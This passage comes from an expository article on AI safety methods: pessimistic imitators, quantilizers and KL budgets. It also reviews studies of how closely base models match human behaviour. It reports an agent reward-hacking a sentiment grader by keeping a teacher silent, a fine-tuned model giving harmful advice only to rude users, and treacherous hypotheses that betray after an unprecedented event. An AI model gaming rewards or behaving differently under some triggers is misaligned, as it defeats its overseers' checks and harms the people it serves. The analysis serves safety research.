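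The number of requests then depends on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the true one. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule for the case of two actions and a human who never acts at random. If the treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m, the system acts when the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than m, since treachery can't have decided the result. It also acts when no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the human. This takes roughly log(1/m) + m/w requests, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With m = 0.001 and w = 0.0001, that is about 20.

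Christiano accepted the sketch for this case but expected m/w to be squared for humans who do act at random. Christiano also thought there was a significant chance that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least 10³⁰ requests. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than some treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the true model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out both what the human would do and when to betray them. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might search for a good predictor and run it, while a program that wrote out the predictor directly would be much longer.

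Nobody has measured this ratio, and the safety result depends on it only through w. A high ratio would make the pessimistic imitator query the demonstrator too often to be practical, but it wouldn't make the imitator unsafe.

### An agent that plans for itself

The minimum over hypotheses comes from an earlier design. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans to maximize reward rather than to imitate anyone. Its hypotheses describe how the world responds to actions. The agent keeps the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fraction β of the total weight, finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of them, and follows the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. A trusted mentor takes over when, according to the agent's models, the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of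 zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved a safety theorem about events that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory. For any such event, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent won't cause the event unless the mentor already has.

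The proof uses the same kind of copy as Theorem 1. For each event, there is a hypothesis that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so no data from before the event can count against it. Such copies lead a Bayesian imitator to allow strange actions, but they lead this agent to avoid the event as a possible disaster. This requires extreme pessimism. If the copy takes 20 extra bits to describe and the true world has a prior weight of 0.01, β must be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1 to keep the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000.

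This agent's guarantee differs from a quantilizer's because it covers things the mentor would never do but doesn't limit how often the agent does things the mentor does rarely. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair, which would seldom happen with the mentor. Choosing heads more often is a harmless improvement. But if the mentor occasionally took a risky shortcut that earned a high reward, the theorem wouldn't rule out the agent taking it much more often, while a 0.01-quantilizer would be at most 100 times as likely as the mentor to take it.

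Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks it could also receive −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

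Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the optimizing part never causes an event first if L is at least a constant times 2 to the power of the event's description length. They also proved that the agent has to defer for safety at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) times, where γ measures how much the agent values future rewards. Ignoring the constant, an event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.01, the agent could then defer for safety up to about 480 million times. As with the imitator, the theorem shows that the number of deferrals is finite, but there could still be too many to tolerate.

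### What the proofs assume

All these results require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that an imitator would still be safe if the best available approximation rarely does anything bad. The argument for the quantilizer supports this. If even one of the kept hypotheses never gives an action more than M times the human's probability, neither does the minimum, however bad the other hypotheses are, and the earlier bound of M/q applies. But if every kept hypothesis makes the same mistake, they agree, so the imitator takes a wrong action without asking for help.

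Computation is the most immediate obstacle. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run quickly makes the imitator computable in principle, but it would still have to weigh an immense number of them. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody knows how to approximate the method efficiently, and no leading language model has been trained this way. They consider ensembles of models a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on an ensemble unless there were a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, in which case running enough hypotheses to detect disagreement would multiply the computation required.

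The method also needs a human who can answer at any moment, and requests are most likely during unprecedented events. A pump operator with two alarms sounding may have seconds to respond. If thousands of plants use the same imitator, one new kind of event could trigger requests at all of them at once. Christiano questioned whether it is safe for every cautious system to stop together.

The bounds on whole histories also assume that the human acts the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. An operator who takes over the plant only twice a year may not know which valve has been sticking, as someone who runs it all day would. That operator's answers would then come from a less careful policy than the one the designers recorded.

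### Plans that no demonstrator would try

In a forum discussion of the paper containing Theorem 1, a reader objected that this approach to safety works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it. Judging results may therefore work further beyond past experience than imitating behaviour does. Another reader doubted this, because if a situation is familiar enough for past rewards to be a guide, past behaviour is probably a guide too.

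Cohen and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance" and aim instead for systems that avoid catastrophe and are still decently superhuman. A quantilizer can reach that level in a limited sense. If a person's plans vary in quality, choosing at random from the best 1% every time gives results that the person would seldom match. But if a cure requires 30 unusual choices in a row, each of which the person would make one time in ten, the plan has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that to at most 10⁻²⁸.

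This restriction comes from Taylor's bound and would apply even if the base were a perfect copy of the person. Pessimism adds another restriction, because it also lowers the probability of good actions on which the hypotheses disagree. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If an achievement is beyond all the mentors, the agent can't reach it either. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

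Whether the objection rules out the method depends on the task. The method can run a pump station a little better than its best operator ever has, but it probably can't invent a new kind of medicine.

### When the demonstrator is the whole web

Pessimism addresses an imitator's uncertainty about what a demonstrator would do, but it can't correct for a bad choice of demonstrator. If designers trained a pessimistic imitator on the text of the web, its hypotheses would be about the process that produced all of that text, and the true hypothesis would include novelists in their actual proportion. With enough data, every hypothesis the imitator kept would assign about a 71% chance that the earlier sentence about the lone night operator leads to a thriller, so the minimum across those hypotheses would also be about 71%. The imitator would continue the thriller without asking anyone, because it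 would no longer be uncertain about the process that produced the web's text.

The theorems would all hold with the web as the demonstrator. The imitator would make no continuation more likely than it is on the web, and a quantilizer would cause at most 1/q times the web's expected harm. In the earlier calculation, in which other authors make up 0.1%, the bound on catastrophe at q = 0.01 stays at 1.1%. Imitating only the careful human would lower it to 0.1%, plus the risk of losing the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues promise protection only against things the demonstrators never attempt, and people on the web have attempted, or at least described, almost everything.

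Designers might try to treat each possible author as a separate hypothesis. If the imitator kept both an engineer and a novelist, it would give a reckless action the lower of their two probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000 from the engineer's report rather than 10% from the thriller. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the hypothesis that produced the record, and no single author produced the web. In the earlier example of a text that drifts toward fiction, the careful author still has 11% of the weight after three dramatic passages, so an imitator with α = 0.05 keeps both authors. After a fourth, the careful author has 0.6% and drops out, which leaves the imitator with only the novelist's probabilities and nothing to compare them with.

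An imitator trained on one careful operator avoids this, in part because of what it counts as evidence. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator changes its weights only when the operator acts. Alarms and messages are observations, not actions, so an emergency alone doesn't make the operator look like a character in a thriller, as it might to a text predictor.

The proofs also assume that the demonstrator being imitated answers the imitator's requests for help, but nobody can answer on behalf of the web. If a careful employee answered instead, the imitator would treat each answer as evidence about what web authors write. For the answers and the training data to describe the same policy, designers would have to start from records of careful employees doing the task, which are far scarcer than web text.

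## Measurements of how closely base models match human behaviour

Researchers have measured how well language models match human behaviour in psychology experiments, economic games and opinion surveys. Base models usually match it more closely than the assistants built from them. But the participants are mostly ordinary volunteers with little at stake, and the rare actions that matter most for a quantilizer barely affect the usual scores.

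### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, participants read strings such as "bloodshed" and "westscheme" and pressed E if the word existed in English or R if it didn't.

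Binz and colleagues scored each model by giving it the transcript up to each human response and recording the probability it assigned to that response. They averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, scored best, at 1.557. If the logarithm is natural, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for each human response, across tasks that range from two-way choices to free word association.

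Binz and colleagues then compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions that had undergone post-training, meaning any training after text prediction. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every pairing. On average, fit fell by d = 0.11 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, by d = 0.14 after training in step-by-step reasoning, and by d = 0.07 after training on images.

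Here d is Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these losses are very small. If both models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d = 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the instruction-tuned model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the ratio between an action's probability under the base distribution and under the trusted policy, and this ratio can be very large for a few actions even when d is small.

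One possible reason for the loss is that post-training makes models overconfident, so they put too much probability on their most probable answer. Binz and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy, which is how often that answer matches the human one. Overconfidence alone would leave accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell too, so post-training must also have changed which answers were most probable.

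Each generation of Qwen base models fitted human behaviour better than the last, but instruction tuning reduced that fit more each time (d = 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5). The reduction was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, that base models may pick these up from text, and that training for correct answers may then overwrite them.

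### Where assistants predict people better

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a much larger advantage for base models in some settings and a disadvantage in others. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller's claims. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

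In games played only once, the post-trained models predicted human choices better than the base models in about four comparisons for every one they lost. In choices between two lotteries, the ratio was about two to one. The post-trained models also predicted better in the opening round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues explain this as a bias in the post-trained models toward behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. Such behaviour is a fair guide to what people do in simple one-off decisions, but over many rounds people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

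Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training reduced the fit in every domain they examined, including risky choices. The two studies measured different things. The transcripts in Psych-201 include each participant's earlier choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues' lottery prompts describe a single problem. Shapira and colleagues also scored models by correlation, which can be high even when the predicted probabilities are wrong.

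A closer match to human behaviour isn't always better for quantilization. The trusted policy is the behaviour of a careful person, and a careful plant operator doesn't retaliate against a rude supervisor. A model biased toward behaviour that people approve of might be closer to that policy than a model that predicts grudges accurately. This is untested, because neither study compared models with careful people. Post-training also leaves a quantilizer with less variety to select from, as a comparison on opinion surveys shows.

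### Simulating a range of opinions

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using a model to study a population. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model directly estimates the percentage of people who would choose each option. Emulation is the relevant ability for quantilization because a quantilizer draws samples from its base distribution.

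The study used 59 questions about economic inequality from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, each with four possible answers. Three base models and their post-trained versions simulated the general public and six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question, and another language model matched them to the four options. Its choices agreed with a human annotator's 74% of the time. The table gives the average total variation distance between the simulated and real survey results, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

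| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at emulation, but they beat a uniform distribution over the four answers, which would have scored 0.271, in only 11 of 21 cases. On another measure, which penalizes an answer less if it is close to the right one on the survey's scale, they beat it in 20 of 21. Sampling noise accounts for some of the distance, since even a perfect simulator would be off by up to about 0.08 with about 80 usable answers per question.

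The post-trained models did badly at emulation largely because their answers were too similar. Their answers to a question overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimation, had the lowest estimation error, at 0.142. An assistant that estimates well might help designers check a base, for instance by estimating how many careful operators would take a given action, even if its own samples would make a poor base.

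The models in this comparison are fairly small. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that developers don't release the base versions of frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models show the same pattern.

### Describing the person in the prompt

Designers who want careful behaviour from a base model would probably first ask for it in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested a related idea by putting a short interview before each transcript, with facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. The interview hardly changed how well models predicted that participant's behaviour, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to vary with age.

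This suggests that adding "the operator is careful" to a prompt might have little effect, but the evidence is indirect. Age and nationality only weakly predict how somebody will behave in a laboratory task, whereas a statement about carefulness describes the behaviour itself. The models could also see all of the participant's earlier responses, which may already have revealed more than the interview did. A description could add more to an operator's prompt that contains no such record.

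In the opinion study, where the models saw no earlier answers about the survey topics, descriptions did have an effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues introduced each group with one line of dialogue, such as "I am a Democrat," and measured how much each pair of groups differed in the simulated answers and in the real ones. For base models, the simulated and real differences had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but the simulated differences were only about 70% as large. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences about twofold. If carefulness worked like party membership, prompting a base model to simulate a careful person would shift its answers in the right direction but not far enough.

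Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts that cast the player as an expert, a novice, or a fair-minded, selfish or emotional person. Base models still won at least 94% of comparisons with each prompt. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but the comparisons don't show whether the expert prompt made the predictions more like an expert's.

### Which characters base models draw on

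A description can only work if the base model has learned what careful people are like. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of this inside the networks. They had post-trained models play up to 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The "assistant axis" is the direction from the average activity across these roles to the model's activity when it answers as its usual self.

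They then gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the text that the post-trained version had written while playing its roles. The main dimensions of variation in the base model's activity were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. The largest ran from bohemians, tricksters and bards to engineers, analysts and researchers. So this base model distinguishes quite sharply between the kinds of character that a quantilizer's designers would want to separate.

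Lu and colleagues also added the assistant axis, at several strengths, to the internal activity of two base models as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each strength and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them. As the strength increased, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, more called themselves friendly, kind or helpful, and far fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose.

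This fits the persona selection model and suggests that designers could steer a base model toward professional personas without relying on a prompt. But the experiment recorded how speakers described themselves, not what they did, and a friendly consultant can still give reckless advice. Steering also produces a new base distribution, and nobody has compared its rate of harm with that of careful people.

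*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether characters pass on behaviour to other characters that resemble them. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on sets of 8,000 short stories. The character giving advice was helpful in half of the stories and of a contrasting type, such as dismissive or sarcastic, in the other half. Each type had an arbitrary habit. When told not to do something, one started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers swapped the habits in some runs to check that neither was easier to learn.

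Afterwards they used sample dialogues to prompt the model to play one of two characters that weren't in the stories, either a helpful assistant or Fred, who would rather watch television than answer questions. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often in all five pairings, and Fred leaned toward the habits of the dismissive and sarcastic characters. The transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining, so habits may spread less easily in ordinary training.

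This supports the idea that prompting a quantilizer's base model for a careful engineer brings in careful behaviour that the designers didn't list, but the prompt can also bring in habits unrelated to being careful. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1, which is not a base model, on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful adviser giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite, so tests with only polite users would have missed the problem.

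### Fine-tuning on human choices

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 covers more than 60,000 participants, 10 million choices and 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it generalised to changed tasks and entirely new domains. Binz and colleagues later tested it on experiments in Psych-201 that it had not been trained on. Its fit improved by d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average gain probably lies between about 0.1 and 0.5.

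This is a larger change than any that Binz and colleagues found from describing participants or from ordinary post-training. It suggests that fine-tuning on records of careful people at work would produce a better base than putting the word "careful" in a prompt. Centaur was trained on data from typical volunteers, though, so the records would have to come from people chosen for their care. Fine-tuning also wouldn't settle what the model should do in an unprecedented event, for the reasons that apply to any imitator.

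Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. A model scored on likelihood predicts each choice from the participant's real history, but in a simulation it has to continue from its own earlier choices, so small errors can build up. The first public version of *Centaur* (2024) reported that the model also succeeded at simulation, with runs that reproduced the spread of behaviour in the population and not just the average participant's behaviour.

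*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) repeated this kind of test. It added the model's own choices and their results to the prompt from the first trial onward, then compared summary statistics for each task with those of real participants. It concluded that Centaur, as a synthetic participant, is not yet comparable to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. A quantilizer that writes long plans depends on its base model's ability to simulate behaviour in this way, so a good likelihood score is not enough reason to choose a base model.

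*Centaur* also tested whether the model would fit behaviour that wasn't human. The model correctly predicted 64% of human responses in one experiment but only 35% of those from an artificial agent with matched statistics. This kind of test is relevant to quantilizers because they need a base that gives inhuman actions very little probability. But accuracy only measures how often the model's most probable response is correct. A model could be wrong every time and still give the artificial agent's choice a probability of 20%, which is far too high for a quantilizer if that choice is harmful.

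### Typical participants and rare actions

These measurements support using base models as models of typical people in ordinary experiments. Most of Psych-201 consists of standard laboratory tasks, such as learning which of several options pays best, choosing between lotteries, recognizing words and remembering lists. In one of the tasks closest to workplace safety, participants try to spot fraudulent emails, but nobody in these experiments could cause physical damage such as a burst pipe.

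A model that fits such participants well must also assign some probability to their mistakes. In the sample transcript that Binz and colleagues print, the participant presses R to indicate that "seaplane" isn't a word. Slips like this are harmless in a laboratory. A trained operator with a checklist and a colleague watching probably makes fewer of them, and a quantilizer could make a harmful slip up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution if the proxy rewarded it.

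The average score also hardly depends on rare behaviour. As with training loss, moving one-thousandth of a model's probability to things no participant would ever do would raise the score only from 1.557 to 1.558. Collecting more transcripts wouldn't help much, because they contain only what people did.

Some methods also leave out the probability that a model gives to responses outside the permitted choices. Shapira and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the permitted choices to add up to 1, and they kept a pair of models as long as each gave those choices at least 80% of its probability on average. Up to 20% could therefore have gone to anything else. In the opinion study, the judge couldn't match 13% to 21% of the base models' answers to any option, and the researchers dropped those answers. That is reasonable in a study of opinions, and many of the answers may have been garbled.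 But a quantilizer samples from the whole distribution, so its designers would need to know what the discarded part contains.

Sampling from the model, as in emulation, reveals behaviour that people would never show, provided the model produces it often enough. A kind of answer that doesn't appear in 100 samples could still have a probability as high as about 3%, and a 0.01-quantilizer could take its entire output from answers of that kind.

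### A test for a quantilizer's base

None of these studies had a base model plan a dangerous task and then examined the plans a quantilizer would keep. Such a test would also need plans from careful people for comparison. For the pump station, many experienced operators could work through the same simulated emergencies, writing a complete plan for each one before learning the outcome. Some of the emergencies should involve events that none of the operators has faced before.

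Designers would then give the base model the exact prompt they intend to use and sample, say, 100,000 plans for an emergency, keeping even the garbled ones. They would rank the plans by the proxy utility and have experts read the top 1%, mixed with the operators' plans so that the experts don't know which are which. The experts would mark any plan that a careful operator would refuse to carry out, and a simulator could help catch harm they overlook.

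If the experts accept all 1,000 of the model's plans, designers can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of a 0.01-quantilizer's output for that emergency is unacceptable, which would mean that unacceptable plans with high scores make up less than about 3 in 100,000 of the base. This limit doesn't cover harmful plans with low scores, but the quantilizer discards those.

Designers can estimate the rate of still rarer harms with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. A language model assigns an exact probability to any text, but a forbidden plan can be worded in countless ways, so looking up the probability of one wording isn't enough. Designers would instead train another model to produce the harm often, sample from it, and weight each harmful plan by how much less probable it is under the base than under the other model. If half of the samples are harmful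 and each is a million times less probable under the base, the estimated rate is 1 in 2 million. The estimate will usually be too low, because it misses kinds of harm that the other model doesn't produce.

The human rate is harder to measure. If none of 1,000 plans by careful operators involves switching off an alarm, the operators' true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. Designers therefore couldn't tell whether the base model takes this action twice as often as careful people or a thousand times as often. For the most serious harms, they would have to set a maximum tolerable rate and keep the base model within it.

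The results would also apply only to the prompts tested. Designers would have to repeat the test with the same emergency written as a plain log, written as a narrated account, and placed at the end of many pages of messages, because each version changes the probabilities the model assigns to different possible authors.

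## Experiments that optimize a reward against a language-model base

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to raise a score while limiting its divergence from a base model, though they did not ask a base model for dangerous plans. They set the limit with a KL budget rather than a quantile, so the results need some conversion before they apply to a quantilizer.

### A teacher rewarded for a cheerful student

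The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines. After each student line, a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, rated how positive the line was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Rewards added up until the transcript reached 256 tokens. A student's happiness is a plausible but imperfect sign of good teaching.

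Mixtral also served as the base policy for the teacher. The agent took Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's next token and adjusted them with a single trained layer. One extra output set how much of the KL budget to use on that token. Each episode started with a budget of 10 or 20 nats, and each token the agent chose reduced it by the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the agent to its probability under Mixtral.

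Cohen and colleagues first tried the more common method, a fixed penalty for each unit of divergence. A small penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They consider the hard budget more robust than industry practice.

The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense for studying how well-optimized agents behave, but it leaves only three agents per budget, all of which raised the score successfully.

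### The agent learns to say nothing

With 20 nats, the agents learned to leave the teacher's lines blank. The student then left its lines blank too, and the rest of the transcript alternated between the two speakers' names with nothing after them.

The classifier treats an empty line as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply would earn more, but the agent collects a reward for every reply, and blank replies are short. If a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and a blank one takes 8, an episode has room for 6 normal exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 blank ones, worth 16. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies.

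Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Mixtral gives a blank line from a teacher a low probability at first, but a higher one after several blanks. If the first three blanks add 5, 2 and 1 nats of divergence and each of the next 29 adds 0.03, the total for the episode is about 9 nats. If every blank added as much as the first, the total would be 160. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 likewise adds divergence once, when it switches, and very little afterwards.

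The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget for the single spacing and couldn't reliably keep the student silent. They still used almost all of their budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens without raising the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Blank replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. Lowering the divergence per token therefore didn't make the agents behave more like the base, which supports the paper's advice to count divergence over a whole episode.

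They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The margins of error, 2 to 5 percentage points, imply about 300 pairs per comparison.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base | Base, 88.7% to 11.3% | Base, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base | Base, 84.7% to 15.3% | Base, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% to 14.3% |

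GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a judge needs little skill to see that a teacher who never answers is worse than one who does. The harm was mild, and Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. They say the silence would probably seem condescending.

### Whether real teachers are ever this silent

By the earlier calculation, a 10-nat agent can make a behaviour certain only if the base shows it at least once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that this silence is more likely under Mixtral than among real teachers, and that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data.

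This judgement about teachers is probably right, but it isn't based on a count. The figure of 1 in 22,000 also applies only to what the agent does in nearly every episode. An agent that does something in half of its episodes can stay within 10 nats even if the base does it only once in 2 billion. Since the 10-nat agents were only partly silent, the budget alone doesn't show how much probability Mixtral gives to complete silence.

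The inference about the data is less secure than the one about teachers. Mixtral learned from documents, and some documents contain speakers' names with nothing after them, such as blank worksheets, script templates and badly copied web pages. After three blank lines, the text is probably from one of these documents, so a perfect text predictor would predict a fourth. A Bayesian imitator of real teachers might also predict more silence, but because no teacher in its data had started a conversation this way. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because it had no second base model trained only on teachers' conversations.

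Under both explanations, a quantilizer's designers face the same problem. The base gives some probability to a behaviour that a careful teacher would avoid, the proxy rewards that behaviour, and an optimizer finds it.

### The budgets as quantiles

A q-quantilizer diverges from its base by at most ln(1/q), so a limit of 10 nats corresponds to a quantile of about 1 in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is about ln n − 1 for large n, so 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 60,000 conversations, and 20 nats to the best of about 1.3 billion. Both limits allow far more selective choices than the quantiles of 0.1 and 0.01 in most of the earlier examples.

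The next table gives the largest share of a quantilizer's output that a behaviour could make up if it occurred in the base at each of these two rates.

| Quantile q | Divergence at most | Base rate 1 in 22,000 | Base rate 1 in 485 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 0.045% | 2 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 0.45% | 2 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 4.5% | 2 in 1 million |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats | 100% | 0.0045% |

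The true rate of complete silence probably lies between these two. If Mixtral were completely silent in more than one in 22,000 episodes, an agent could have copied just those episodes using less than 10 nats, and the 10-nat agents would presumably have learned to stay silent, as the 20-nat agents did. This assumes that training found the way to stay silent that uses the fewest nats, which is uncertain for a policy with one trained layer.

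On these figures, a 0.01-quantilizer of whole conversations would return a completely silent conversation less than 0.5% of the time. That rate is reassuring for a rude teacher, but it would not be for a pump station if the equivalent behaviour were switching off the alarm.

A milder form of the same flaw could still appear. The top 1% of Mixtral's conversations, ranked by this reward, would probably contain many short exchanges like "Thank you!" and "You're welcome!", because their reward per token is high. Such conversations are poor teaching, but people really do talk this way.

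A KL budget also protects less than a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer with q at 1 in 22,000 would show the 1-in-2-billion behaviour in at most about one in 88,000 episodes, compared with half of episodes under the KL budget.

### What the design leaves open

Mixtral dates from 2023, and a better predictor might give blank conversations less probability. The reward was also crude. A designer could remove this exploit by scoring empty lines as zero, though the agent might then settle on some other short, repetitive exchange. The experiment shows that an optimizer can push a real base model into an unwanted pattern on a modest budget, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with a carefully made reward.

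The experiment also did not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is favoured for its simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward. Nor did it test the case in Theorem 1, where an agent waits for an unprecedented event. Nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations, and the agents started switching in the first few replies.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the same problem with fixed penalties in reinforcement learning with a grader that the model could exploit. With no penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under one of the tested prompt openings. A strong enough penalty on KL divergence from the initial model reduced this to zero under every opening. But accuracy then stayed within 3 percentage points of the initial model's, so the penalty also prevented most of the useful learning. The paper's own method, a different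 kind of penalty, stopped the exploitation and kept the gain in accuracy.

It is no longer safe to assume that leading language models are trained with a KL penalty to a predictive base. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all of them were, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work that omits the penalty. Even with a penalty, developers who train in several stages may measure each stage's divergence from the previous stage's model. The allowed divergence then compounds across stages, as it does when a system quantilizes each step separately.

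### The comparison with adversarial examples

In a forum discussion of the Mixtral experiment, a reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. The silent teacher maximizes a faulty reward while staying close to the base model, much as an attacker maximizes the classifier's error while staying close to the original image.

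A KL budget on a language model rules out some exploits that a limit on pixel changes would allow. The pixel limit permits any pattern of small changes, however improbable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and an attack may need to push many of them in particular directions. If only 100 had to be right, random noise would get them right once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, so producing the attack reliably would require a KL divergence of 69 nats from the noise. A KL budget of 10 nats would prevent that. Behaviour that exploits a KL budget has to be something the base produces fairly often by chance, such as the silent conversations.

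The reader also suggested checking outputs at several scales, so that a text has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. "The teacher never replies" would look odd in a summary, even though each blank line is unsurprising after the previous one. The reader wasn't sure that an odd summary would also be improbable.

If the checks on transcripts and summaries use the same base model and the same 10-nat limit, the second check adds nothing, because summarizing cannot increase the divergence between two policies. Designers could set a tighter limit for summaries, but even with a limit of 2 nats, an agent could be silent in about a quarter of episodes when the base is silent in only one in 22,000. A quantilizer with the same 2-nat limit would be silent in at most 0.03% of episodes.

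Summaries would help more if designers compared them with records of real teachers. A few thousand examples are too few to estimate the probability of a particular 256-token conversation, but enough to estimate how often a teacher never replies. If the teacher replies in all 3,000 recorded conversations, the real rate of silence is very probably below 0.1%, and designers can reject a policy that is silent much more often than that. This check catches only behaviour that the summary mentions.

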